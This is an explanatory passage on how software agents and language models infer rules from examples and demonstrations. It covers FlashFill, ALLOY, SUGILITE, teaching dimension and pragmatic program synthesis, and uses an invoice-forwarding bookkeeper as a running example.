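After a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both graphs. If no program does, it puts the two examples in separate groups and looks for a condition that tells them apart, such as whether the input contains a comma. Unlike Eager, it can therefore learn some conditions. FlashFill tries to keep the number of groups small, because a program with a separate case for every example would fit all the examples but wouldn't generalise to new inputs.

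FlashFill then has to pick a program from those that remain, and it picks the simplest according to a set of ranking rules. Among other things, it prefers:

- fewer pieces to more;
- text copied from the input to fixed text;
- the start or end of the input to other landmarks;
- a landmark, such as a hyphen, to a fixed number of characters.

Gulwani admits that some of these preferences are subjective but reports that they work well. On more than 100 problems, mostly from help forums and Excel's developers, users never needed more than four rounds, and typically needed only one if they began with an example of each format in their data.

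### A name that needs a second example

The ranking can still choose the wrong program. One of Gulwani's problems is to turn full names into a surname and an initial. Suppose the user gives one example, "George Ciprian Necula", which should become "Necula, G.", and suppose the program correctly takes the last word as the surname. The G could come from several places, and these lead to different results for the next name in the column, "Dr. Eran Yahav":

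| Where the program gets the initial | Result for "Dr. Eran Yahav" |
|---|---|
| The first letter of the input | Yahav, D. |
| A fixed letter G | Yahav, G. |
| The first letter of the third word from the end | Yahav, D. |
| The first letter of the first word with no full stop after it | Yahav, E. |

All four programs fit the first example. The ranking rules put the one that uses the first letter of the input at the top, because that letter is copied and comes from the start of the text. This preference works for most names, but here it produces "Yahav, D." The user corrects the cell to "Yahav, E.", which gives FlashFill a second example and rules out the first three programs. The fourth is right for both names and for "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher".

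The second example determines the rule for the initial but not for the surname. In both names the surname is the third word as well as the last, so a program that takes the third word would fit the examples as well as one that takes the last. The third-word program would fail on "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher", whose surname is the fourth word. Both programs would fail on "Ken McMillan, II", and the user would have to supply another example, from which FlashFill could learn to take the word before a comma if there is one.

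A program can also give the right results for the wrong reason. A colleague of Gulwani's had a list of web addresses with the number of visits to each, and wanted to keep the numbers only for addresses in a folder called "pictures". FlashFill's prototype couldn't test for that word, so it learned to keep the numbers for addresses with six slashes, which in this list were exactly the addresses in the pictures folder.

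Gulwani argues that a spreadsheet tool only needs to narrow the possible programs to ones that give the same output for every row in the user's spreadsheet, without identifying the single correct one. That is reasonable when all the rows are already there. But a skill file for sorting invoices has to work on future invoices, and a rule based on six slashes could fail as soon as someone reorganised the folders.

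### Why it matters how someone chose the examples

SMARTedit and FlashFill both check only whether a rule fits the examples. They don't use the user's reasons for choosing those examples over others, which can be important evidence about which rule the user intended.

Another firm has 100 invoices. Fifty of them exceed 500 euros, including all ten from a supplier called Acme. An agent sees the firm's bookkeeper forward three invoices, all from Acme. The rule could be to forward invoices over 500 euros or to forward invoices from Acme. Both rules fit, so both stay in the version space.

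Bayes' rule offers a way to compare them. It multiplies how plausible each rule was beforehand, known as its *prior*, by its *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting these examples if the rule is right. Suppose the bookkeeper picked the three invoices in order to teach the agent, drawing each one at random, with replacement, from all the invoices that the rule covers:

| | Over 500 euros | From Acme |
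|---|---|---|
| Invoices the rule covers | 50 | 10 |
| Probability of drawing one particular invoice | 1/50 | 1/10 |
| Probability of drawing these three | (1/50)³ = 1 in 125,000 | (1/10)³ = 1 in 1,000 |

The three examples are 125 times as probable under the Acme rule as under a rule covering all invoices over 500 euros. Under the second rule, 40 of the 50 invoices the bookkeeper could have chosen are from other suppliers, so drawing Acme three times in a row would be quite a coincidence.

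Now suppose the three Acme invoices were the first three in a pile whose order has nothing to do with the rule. Given these invoices, the bookkeeper would have forwarded all three under either rule, so the likelihoods are equal and the agent has learned nothing about which rule is right.

How the examples were chosen can reverse the agent's conclusion. Suppose the agent initially thought a rule about amounts was 20 times as plausible as one about Acme. If the bookkeeper chose the examples to teach, the odds become 125 to 20, or about 6 to 1, in favour of the Acme rule. If they came from the top of the pile, the odds stay at 20 to 1 in favour of the rule about amounts.

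The same three examples therefore carry more information when someone has chosen them to teach. An agent that treats an ordinary morning's recording as a chosen set will tend to infer too narrow a rule, and here it would forward large invoices only from Acme. An agent that treats a chosen set as an ordinary recording ignores what the person's choices suggest about the rule. The person can prevent both mistakes by saying where the examples came from.

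The calculation assumes that teachers choose examples at random, which real teachers rarely do. The case for Acme is stronger if the teacher was careful, because a careful teacher who meant all large invoices would have avoided showing three from one supplier. It is weaker if the teacher might have carelessly taken all three from the same folder.

### Language models supply their own ranking

The designers of SMARTedit and FlashFill wrote their systems' preferences by hand, but a language model learns its preferences from its training text. When a developer gives it some examples and asks for a program that fits them, it is more likely to write some programs than others, and these probabilities serve as the ranking. Chan and Cotterell use them explicitly as the prior in Bayes' rule.

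This prior includes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, give the example of a column in which "NY" becomes "New York" and "CA" becomes "California". Copying pieces of the input cannot turn "CA" into "California", but a language model can recognise the abbreviations and write a program that contains the names of the states. Similarly, a model that has read about office procedures has reason to consider new suppliers before the alphabet, though models also have less helpful preferences among the features of an example.

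In 2024, Li and Ellis found that even with this knowledge, models did poorly at programming by example unless they were trained further on problems of the same kind. With that training, a model with 33 billion parameters (its internal numerical settings) solved 82 per cent of a set of text-editing problems, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill. It usually had to write tens or hundreds of programs per problem, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit the examples. At least one of its programs was correct for 88 per cent of the problems. In the six per cent of problems that make up the difference, the model had written a correct program, but the procedure picked a wrong one that also fitted the examples.

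The trained model's performance also depended on being trained on similar problems. A smaller version solved 76 per cent of the test problems when its training problems came from the same collection as the test, and 59 per cent when they came from an easier collection.

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how often a program fits the examples but is still wrong. Each model received ten inputs and outputs of a hidden function and had to write a program that did the same. A testing tool then searched for inputs on which the program and the function gave different outputs. The best model tested was OpenAI's o3-mini. Its first program fitted all ten examples in 67.6 per cent of cases but also passed the further tests in only 38.9 per cent, so more than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong.

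The model did better when it could see the function's name, such as "is_palindrome". When it could request more examples and had two chances to test its program, it succeeded on 52.7 per cent of the functions without the name and 59.5 per cent with it. In a separate comparison, raising the limit on examples from 10 to 30 made a similar difference, increasing the success rate from 51.3 to 56.1 per cent.

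Models can also fail because they find no rule that fits the examples. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) asked models to work out a series of text replacements, where one replacement can create or destroy the text that a later one needs. Any series that turned the inputs into the outputs counted as correct, so ambiguity could not make an answer wrong. Models such as GPT-5 still solved fewer than 5 per cent of the hard problems with long series.

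Better methods have since reduced this second kind of failure. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (2025) describes strategies for splitting a problem into parts. These strategies solved about 30 per cent of the problems that a model could not solve by reviewing its own attempts. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) reports that an agent for inferring code from examples outperformed earlier programming-by-example systems at every level of difficulty. Newer models should also find fitting programs more often than o3-mini or GPT-5 did. But even with a more capable model, the examples don't determine which fitting program the person meant.

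One remedy is to let the learner ask the user questions. Chan and Cotterell have a language model propose many programs and then ask the user for the output on an input where the programs disagree. The number of questions depends on the right program's prior probability. If each answer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, finding a program with a prior of 1 in 1,000 takes at most 9 questions, and finding one with a prior of 1 in a million takes at most 19.

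On the *CodeARC* functions, the method raised accuracy for five of six fairly small models, by up to 22 percentage points, and lowered it for the sixth. The best result was still only 41.5 per cent. One cause was overconfidence. The programs to which a model gave the highest probabilities were right much less often than those probabilities implied, so the method often stopped asking questions too soon. An agent may therefore proceed without questions even when the examples are unclear.

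Conditions also remain hard to learn from a single example. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a system for instructors who check a language model's comments on students' programs. The instructor revises one comment, and the system works out a rule for revising others. The revision shows what should change but "not when it should recur", so the system lets the instructor inspect where the rule would apply. Similarly, when the bookkeeper moves the locksmith's $180 invoice to the manager's queue, the agent can see where that invoice belongs, but the reason could be that the supplier is new, that it is a locksmith, or that the amount is under $200.

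## Deciding whether to show, tell or do both

A sentence of explanation can supply the reason that a correction or a recording leaves out. If the bookkeeper had said "we've never used this locksmith before" while moving the $180 invoice, the agent would have had little need to guess why. But explanations in words can also be incomplete, and the bookkeeper's original instruction didn't mention new suppliers.

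Which method works better depends partly on whether the person can put the procedure into words. The bookkeeper can state the $1,000 limit in one sentence, but would need a page to explain which menus to open in the accounting software, and might misremember some of them. So it makes sense to tell the agent the limit and show it the menus.

A demonstration always shows the steps in a particular order, even when the person could have done them in any order. In one of Li and colleagues' tests of ALLOY, which learns web tasks from demonstrations, the workflow it produced ran two independent subtasks one after the other. The user wanted them to run at the same time and had to edit the workflow. Similarly, a recording may show the bookkeeper entering an invoice before forwarding it, but only the bookkeeper can say whether that order is necessary.

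Some exceptions never appear on the screen. If a director approves invoices while the manager is on leave in August, a recording from March won't show it, so someone has to tell the agent. A task that comes up once rarely justifies a recording, because it is usually quicker to type a request and correct the result. A daily task can be worth the time it takes to give both a demonstration and an explanation.

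### When people teach other people

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared showing and telling in an online game played by a teacher and a learner. The shapes on the screen were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds. Each shape was worth plus or minus one point, but only the teacher could see which. The learner had eight seconds to move around the screen and collect shapes. Then the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learner what each kind of shape was worth.

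The first experiment had 416 participants. In the easiest version, a single feature determined a shape's value, so all blue shapes might be good and all pink ones bad. In the harder versions, a combination of features determined it, such as solid and pink or hollow and blue. Learners gave more correct answers when their teachers used language rather than demonstrations, and the advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The published regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, and about 3.5 times as high for the most complex one.

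Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, though the evidence for this was weaker. Someone who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else bad. The bookkeeper's rule also combines two features, the amount and whether the supplier is new. If most invoices forwarded in an ordinary week are large, an agent that only watches could learn the limit but miss the part about new suppliers.

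A second experiment, with 568 people, tested why language had worked better. Some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or filling, so they had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". On the harder of the two rules, their learners did much worse than those whose teachers could see the features. On the easy rule, their learners still worked out the answer but scored fewer points along the way. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations, because most teachers played as well as they could. Three quarters of all demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for the level.

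Sumers and colleagues conclude that language can convey a rule directly, while a learner has to infer the rule from the examples in a demonstration. The word "pink" covers every pink shape, including those the learner hasn't seen, but it works only if the teacher and learner can both tell which shapes are pink. Similarly, the words "new supplier" are of little use to an agent that can't open the supplier list.

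On the harder rule, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, while their learners found it difficult. A person who finds a task easy to demonstrate may therefore overestimate how much the agent has understood. But teachers can do more than perform the task well. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people crossed a grid of tiles either just to complete the task or to show someone else how. Those showing someone else stepped on a greater variety of safe tiles and went back over their route more, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10.

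The advantage of language depends on the teacher mentioning everything that matters. In an earlier paper, also called *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) found that many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects but mentioned the worthless ones later or not at all. Telling was also fairly easy in the 2023 experiments because most teachers who used language had the few relevant features in front of them, whereas the bookkeeper has no list of the features that might matter. Learners couldn't ask questions in those experiments, and being able to do so might have helped with either method.

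### What the ALLOY study found

The ALLOY study used tasks closer to office work. Li and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 20 to 24 and gave them three jobs to delegate to a web agent: posting about a trip on social media, planning a weekend away, and collecting news about changes to US visa rules. The researchers classed these as easy, medium and hard. Each participant used a different method for each task. They demonstrated one in the browser, wrote a prompt for a single agent for another, and built a workflow by hand for the third. Four people therefore tried each method on each task, and they judged for themselves whether the first result was satisfactory:

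| Task | Demonstration | Prompt | Hand-built workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (easy) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Weekend trip (medium) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news (hard) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

In Li and colleagues' study, demonstrations outperformed prompts on first attempts at the easy task, where all four demonstrations worked and only one of the four prompts did. On the two harder tasks combined, prompts worked six times out of eight and demonstrations five times. Yet Li and colleagues write that prompts "proved competitive with demonstration" on the easy task and that the advantages of demonstration emerged as tasks became more complex. They seem to base this on interviews, in which several participants said that prompting felt more straightforward for the social media task.

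The numbers are too small to establish either pattern. Demonstrations and prompts together produced 16 satisfactory results in 24 attempts. If chance alone had divided those 16 between the two methods, a gap of at least two would occur about two times in three. Even a four-to-one split on the easy task, in either direction, would occur about one time in seven. Hand-built workflows, which involved neither a demonstration nor help from an AI agent, had the best total.

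The participants' ratings favour demonstration more clearly. For the two harder tasks, they rated their overall experience at 6.13 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.00 with prompts. They also gave demonstration better scores for ease of authoring, cognitive demand and success. But each average comes from only eight ratings, and the researchers compared the two methods on at least eight measures. Four of the differences were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the smallest p-value was 0.015. A standard correction for eight comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006, so none of the four differences would remain significant.

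Participants rated themselves as more successful with demonstration on the harder tasks, although slightly fewer were satisfied with the first result. The study is reasonable evidence that people like to teach this way, but it doesn't show that demonstrations improve the agent's work. The agents that carried out the tasks ran on GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than those available in late 2026, so the success rates may not hold for current agents.

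Showing also helps when people can't yet write a good prompt. In the interviews, some participants said they began without a complete plan and worked out what they wanted while doing the task. One participant also felt that a demonstration included "some personal value judgment" that a prompt might miss.

However, ALLOY couldn't have learned the bookkeeper's whole job because it doesn't support conditions, loops or recovery from errors. It could have learned how to forward an invoice but not how to decide which ones to forward.

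Participants showed ALLOY a task by demonstrating it, then typed a sentence telling it how to adapt the workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to New York instead of Chicago. All 12 succeeded within two attempts.

### How people mix doing, speaking and pointing

In *The Turvy Experience*, Maulsby describes a 1990 experiment in which people could combine methods however they liked. They taught an agent called Turvy to reformat a bibliography, for example by adding a heading with the first author's surname and the year to each entry. Turvy was a researcher behind a screen, following strict rules about what the agent could understand. It responded to words like "before" and "colon" but had no concept of a title or an author. Four people took part in a pilot, and eight in the main experiment.

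Maulsby expected people to demonstrate, speak and point at things Turvy should notice. They readily demonstrated and gave spoken hints, but hardly ever pointed at anything except to select it for editing. A participant typically did one example and let Turvy try the next. Some thought at first that they should describe every special case in advance, but found it easier to wait until one came up.

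A participant, Kate, taught Turvy to copy the surname before the first colon. This worked until Turvy reached an entry with two authors and picked the second author's surname. Kate selected the first author's surname instead and explained that it came before the comma. Turvy then proposed looking for the word before the first comma or colon, and Kate agreed.

Open questions were less successful. Turvy picked only "Lehn" from the name "van Lehn", and when Kate corrected it, Turvy asked what was different about this case. Kate was confused at first, then answered that the two words made up the author's last name. This was correct but didn't help Turvy, which had no concept of a last name.

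Maulsby found that proposing a guess was the best way to get a useful answer. Participants almost always replied with the correct feature, even when Turvy hadn't mentioned it. If the bookkeeper's agent asked, "Did you forward this because it's from a locksmith?", the answer might well be "No, because we've never used them."

Maulsby acknowledges that a human playing a computer may show more intelligence than the rules allow. The participants also knew they were talking to a person, and most said they would have spoken less if Turvy had been in another room, connected by phone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which questions people can answer than of how much they would talk to a real agent. Language models can now recognize surnames, so Kate's explanation would probably be enough for one, but they still lack information about what a particular firm means by "the usual supplier".

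### Letting words and actions explain each other

*SUGILITE* (2017) introduced a working system for Android phones that combined speech and demonstration. When the system didn't know how to carry out a spoken command, the user could demonstrate it in the phone's ordinary apps. Li, Mitchell and Myers explain in *Demonstration + Natural Language* (2021) how the system used the command to interpret the demonstration. Suppose a user says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then taps "Iced Cappuccino" in the Starbucks app. Because the drink's name appears in both the command and the menu, SUGILITE treats the drink as a parameter. It then collects the other drinks on the menu as possible values, so the user can order a latte next time without another demonstration.

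Matching words in this way doesn't explain every choice. A user who taps a restaurant in a list might want the one with the most reviews, the cheapest steakhouse, or one that offers bonus points. SUGILITE therefore prompts the user for an explanation. It searches the screen for items that fit the explanation, then highlights the intended restaurant in red and any other matches in yellow, so the user can see what the explanation doesn't exclude. In a preliminary study with 45 people, participants gave useful explanations that would also apply to other cases.

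A demonstration can also explain a word. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019) presents PUMICE, an agent that learns concepts and conditions from conversation and demonstrations. If a user says "If it is hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", the agent asks how to tell whether it is hot. The user might answer that it is hot when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, then open a weather app to show where to find the temperature. If the user later mentions a hot oven, the agent asks whether "hot" has the same meaning. The user can say no, set a threshold of 400 degrees and show the agent the oven's app.

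This would suit the bookkeeper's job well. The bookkeeper could say "forward it if the supplier is new", and the agent would ask how to tell. The bookkeeper would then open the supplier list and search for Ostrow. The sentence supplies the condition, which ALLOY couldn't learn, and the demonstration shows the agent how to check it.

Robotics researchers have tested a similar combination with language models. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) consider a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user guides the arm along a path and says "Stay away" without saying from what. The system gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path detours around the laptop, the model can infer that the user meant "Stay away from the laptop."

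A language model then picks out which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. During training, the system penalises the robot's rule for scoring paths if changing only the irrelevant numbers changes a score. This discourages the robot from learning accidental features of the demonstrations. With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used language without this step.

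The results for vague instructions were more modest. In a simulation with only six simple preferences, the model recovered the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. Of the numbers it picked as relevant, 53 per cent were relevant when it had only the vague instruction, 71 per cent when a demonstration had clarified the instruction, and 79 per cent when the instruction was clear from the start. A demonstration can partly make up for a vague instruction, but it is better to write a clear one.

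The comparison with the shortest path could also be useful in an office, where an agent could work out what it would have done from the written instruction alone, then ask about any differences from the demonstration. Recent computer-use systems already combine the written text and demonstrations this would need. *UI-Mate* (2026) pairs a written instruction with a demonstration divided into subtask goals, and *Work2Skill* (2026) converts recordings into written skills.

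### A rule of choice

For a task that won't recur, the person should write a request and correct the result. For a recurring task, it makes sense to start with what the person can state clearly: the purpose, any limits, any steps that must follow a fixed order, and exceptions that a recording wouldn't show. Xing and colleagues found that demonstrations helped agents only on vaguely described tasks. In the LegacyWorld tests, instructions written by experts worked better than recorded ones.

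The person should then demonstrate the parts that are hard to describe, and any decision they make without quite knowing how. They should explain why they made each choice that could go differently next time. Before the first real run, the agent should state the rule it has learned and point out where the instruction and the demonstration conflict, since people find it easier to correct a guess than to answer an open question.

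The bookkeeper's written instruction is to file any invoice under $1,000, but in the recording the bookkeeper forwards a $240 invoice from Ostrow Catering. If the agent asks about this conflict, the bookkeeper will probably remember the rule about new suppliers. But the agent can notice the conflict only if the recording includes an invoice like Ostrow's.

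## Choosing examples that rule out the wrong rules

A person teaching an agent should choose examples instead of recording whatever arrives, because a morning's invoices may not include one that separates the right rule from the wrong ones. Suppose a bookkeeper forwards three invoices, all from Acme and all over 500 euros. The agent could infer that it should forward invoices over 500 euros or that it should forward invoices from Acme. Forwarding another Acme invoice, for 900 euros, would rule out neither, because it fits both rules. A 700-euro invoice from another supplier, Brandt, would rule out one of them whether or not the bookkeeper forwarded it, because it fits only the first.

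### Finding a case on which the rules disagree

The same idea works for a longer list of rules. Here is what five rules would do with four invoices:

| Candidate rule: forward an invoice if... | Acme, 900 euros | Brandt, 700 euros | Acme, 80 euros | Brandt, 120 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is an invoice of any kind | Forward | Forward | Forward | Forward |
| it is over 500 euros | Forward | Forward | File | File |
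| it is from Acme | Forward | File | Forward | File |
| it is from Acme and over 500 euros | Forward | File | File | File |
| it is from Acme or over 500 euros | Forward | Forward | Forward | File |

The 900-euro invoice is useless for teaching, since all five rules forward it. The other three invoices together identify any rule in the table, because no two rows match in all three of those columns.

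All ten of the firm's Acme invoices are over 500 euros, so no invoice in the pile can show the agent whether the rule is "from Acme" or "from Acme and over 500 euros". An 80-euro Acme invoice would, but there isn't one, so the bookkeeper has to make one up or tell the agent how it would be handled. This is worth doing only if Acme might send a small invoice.

The rule "forward every invoice" fits any number of forwarded invoices, so only one that was filed instead can rule it out. The 120-euro invoice would do this, but the bookkeeper may also see no point in showing it, because nobody needs to approve it. Researchers call a case that the correct rule doesn't apply to a *negative example*, and a folder of last month's forwarding emails contains none.

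The general method is to list the rules an agent could plausibly have learned so far, find a case where those rules give different answers, and show the agent how to handle it. The teacher repeats this until only the right rule is left. However, a teacher can't deliberately test a rule they haven't thought of. Varying everything that shouldn't matter across the examples can rule out some of these wrong rules too.

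### How few examples can be enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples a helpful teacher needs. For each rule, they take the smallest set of examples that leaves it as the only candidate. The *teaching dimension* of a list of rules is the size of that set for the rule that needs the most examples:

teaching dimension = max over rules (min number of examples that single out the rule)

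In the table above, forwarding Brandt's 120-euro invoice is enough to single out "an invoice of any kind". The next three rules need two examples each, and "from Acme or over 500 euros" needs three, so the teaching dimension is 3. These counts hold for any learner that drops every rule an example contradicts, whatever its preferences.

Choosing examples well reduces the number needed most when there are many possible rules. Suppose an invoice has ten yes-or-no features, such as being in a foreign currency, and the firm forwards only invoices that have three particular features. A rule could require any combination of the ten, so there are 1,024 possible rules. Goldman and Kearns show that four examples are enough to teach the right one. The teacher forwards one invoice that has only the three required features, which proves that the other seven aren't required. The teacher then files, rather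 than forwards, three invoices that each lack only a different one of the three. For randomly drawn examples, the formula for version spaces gives about 100, and that still allows an error rate of up to 10 per cent.

For a rule with "or" in it, the teacher does the reverse, starting with a case to leave alone and adding one reason at a time. The first bookkeeper, who forwards invoices of $1,000 or more and anything from a new supplier, could use an invoice from Palmer Print:

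| Invoice | Action | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer Print, $999, paid before, marked urgent, first in the pile | File | Urgency, position and the letter P are not reasons to forward, and the limit is above $999 |
| The same invoice for $1,000 | Forward | The limit is $1,000 |
| The same $999 invoice, if Palmer were a new supplier | Forward | A new supplier is a reason to forward |

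The original pile left 2,290 possible whole-dollar limits, while the first two rows here leave one. But the result depends on which rules the agent considers. If "new supplier and over $200" is among them, the bookkeeper also needs to forward an invoice for a few dollars from a new supplier to rule it out.

Some simple rules take many examples to teach. Suppose a firm has 50 suppliers and the agent considers 51 rules. One is to forward every invoice, and each of the others is to forward every invoice except those from one supplier. The bookkeeper can teach an exception by filing one invoice from that supplier, but has to forward an invoice from each of the 50 to teach that there are no exceptions. Goldman and Kearns use a list of rules like this to show how much a single rule can raise the teaching dimension. In practice, the bookkeeper can just tell the agent that there are no exceptions.

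Finding the smallest set of examples can take a computer impractically long when there are many rules and cases. A good shortcut is to pick the case that removes the most wrong rules, then repeat with the wrong rules that remain.

### What people do when they know they are teaching

Most people choose helpful examples without this theory. *Showing versus Doing* considers teaching someone the idea of even numbers. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 are much better examples than 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either set.

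Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this behaviour with two linked formulas:

P(teacher picks the examples | rule) ∝ P(learner infers the rule | examples)^α

P(learner infers the rule | examples) ∝ P(teacher picks the examples | rule) × P(rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first formula, the teacher tends to pick examples that would lead a learner to the right rule. The number α sets the strength of this tendency, and when it is zero the teacher picks any true example at random. The second formula is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows the teacher chooses this way. Each formula depends on the other's result, so the researchers start with randomly chosen examples and recalculate both until the numbers stop changing.

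A test of the model used a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points inside or outside it, so that a learner can work out where it is. The 18 people who taught strongly preferred the corners for points inside the rectangle, and put nearly all their outside points close to its edge. Like a $999 invoice and a $1,000 one, these examples are close to the boundary on either side.

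Learners also considered how the examples were chosen. Those told that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not. In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Those who believed a teacher had picked the three examples accepted a narrower range of lengths than those who believed the examples were random.

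People also act differently when they are demonstrating a task than when they are only doing it. In the coloured-tile game, people who were showing retraced their steps more, and a standard learning program that made no allowance for teaching learned more from them than from people who were just playing. *Showing versus Doing* also reports an experiment with three possible goals on a grid. A player heading for the goal at the upper right could go right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first initially looks like heading for the goal at the lower right. For the two goals with a clearer route, players who knew that a partner would watch took that route in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for players who only had to reach the goal.

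These habits may be hard to recognize in a recording. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in a later paper that a pause, a repetition or an exaggerated movement can carry a special meaning, but only if both sides understand that the person is trying to communicate. If the bookkeeper lingers over the supplier list, an agent could take the pause as a hint or as a sign of a slow computer.

### When the agent expects helpful examples

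Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built a program synthesizer that reasons like Shafto's learners, considering which examples a helpful user would have given for each candidate program. They call this *pragmatic* synthesis, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

Their smallest illustration has a row of four cells, some of which a hidden unbroken line covers. The user reveals that the line covers the second and third cells. Four lines fit:

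| Cells covered | Literal program | Pragmatic program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 25% | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 21% |
| 1 to 4 | 25% | 19% |

The literal program checks only whether a line fits the revealed cells, so all four lines are equally likely. The pragmatic program ranks the shortest line first, because a user with a longer one in mind would have been more likely to reveal one of its outer cells. The two middle rows differ only because the pragmatic program also uses the order in which the user revealed the cells.

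In a study with 48 people, Pu and colleagues used patterns of coloured symbols on a seven-by-seven grid, which 17,976 different programs could produce. Participants placed symbols one at a time until a robot guessed the whole pattern. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77 per cent found the pragmatic robot easier. Several said they could just mark the pattern's corners for the pragmatic robot, but also had to show the literal robot blank squares outside the pattern.

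A simple ranking rule would have achieved much of this improvement. When a computer played the teacher, the pragmatic program needed 3.34 symbols on average, and a program that ranked patterns by hand-written preferences needed 3.8. The pragmatic method's advantage is that nobody has to write the preferences.

The method can go badly wrong when the person wasn't choosing examples to be helpful. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that watches someone walk on the pavement and must decide whether walking on the grass is also allowed. An ordinary walker who may use both takes the pavement half the time, while a teacher showing that the grass is allowed would always walk on it. If the robot starts at even odds and expects ordinary walking, Bayes' rule gives a probability of one in three that the grass is allowed. If it expects teaching, the probability is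 zero. If the person was just walking to work, a robot that expects teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden without good evidence. An agent could similarly conclude that credit notes never need approval because a recording of an ordinary morning happens to contain no credit notes.

The opposite mistake, treating a lesson as ordinary behaviour, does less harm. Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the person and the robot share a goal, a literal robot (one that treats all behaviour as ordinary) with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot responds as well as possible to ordinary behaviour, so it does at least as well there as the robot that expects teaching. A person who adapts to the literal robot in order to teach it can only improve the result.

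They also tested both kinds of robot on the recorded moves from the tile game. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the mathematical model of teaching fit only 70 per cent of these people better than the model of ordinary play did.

This seems to contradict Pu's study, but participants there saw the robot's guess after every symbol and could learn what it expected, while people in the tile game got no such feedback. An agent working from a single recording is in a similar position to Milli and Dragan's robots, so it should interpret the recording literally unless the person says they chose the examples to teach.

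### Letting the agent ask

People can only choose examples that rule out the wrong rules they imagine, but an agent can compare the rules it is considering and ask about a case that would separate them. For example, after the bookkeeper corrects how it handled the locksmith's $180 invoice, the agent could ask what to do with a $180 invoice from a locksmith the firm uses regularly. If the bookkeeper says to file it, the reason for the correction was neither the trade nor the small amount, so the remaining explanation is that the supplier was new.

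*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) tested questions like this in FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few examples, and FlashProg finds programs that fit. It then compares its preferred program's results on the rest of the file with those of up to ten alternatives. At the first difference, it asks the user which result is right, such as "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards" for an author's name. The user can also choose neither, and the answer becomes a new example. Another version of the tool lets users read the program in English and replace parts of it.

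Twenty-nine people completed three tasks, one with the basic tool, one with the questions and one with the readable program:

| | Questions | Readable program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic tool | Fewer (p = 0.01) | Fewer (p = 0.06) |
| Time compared with the basic tool | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| People who used the feature | 27 of 29 | 13 of 29 |

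Only the reduction in errors from the questions is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. More than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish, so the ratings come from the more persistent users. The questions didn't make people more willing to trust the program on other files. Users had some reason for caution, because FlashProg took its questions from the current file. As with the pile that had no small Acme invoice, you can't use a file to tell apart two programs that give the same results on everything in it.

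Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that choosing the best question is hard in general, and they approximate it by picking one informative question at a time. If the five rules in the Acme table are equally plausible, Brandt's 700-euro invoice is a good one to ask about first, because the answer leaves either two or three of them. Asking about Brandt's 120-euro invoice would probably leave four.

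An agent must also recognise when it needs to ask. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models labelled sentences that fitted two rules. If "The researcher is in the museum" is X and "The bear is in the meadow" is Y, the label could depend on whether the subject is human or whether the place is indoors. "The bear is in the museum" would be Y under the first rule and X under the second. With only two examples to go on, people and the better models mostly got about half the answers right. When an instruction named the feature that determined the label, people made no errors on five of the six tasks, and the best model came close. With up to 20 examples and no such instruction, the best model did better than people, but all the models fell well short of an ideal learner. These models are now long out of date. The test also required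 an answer of X or Y, so neither people nor models could reply that the examples fitted both rules.

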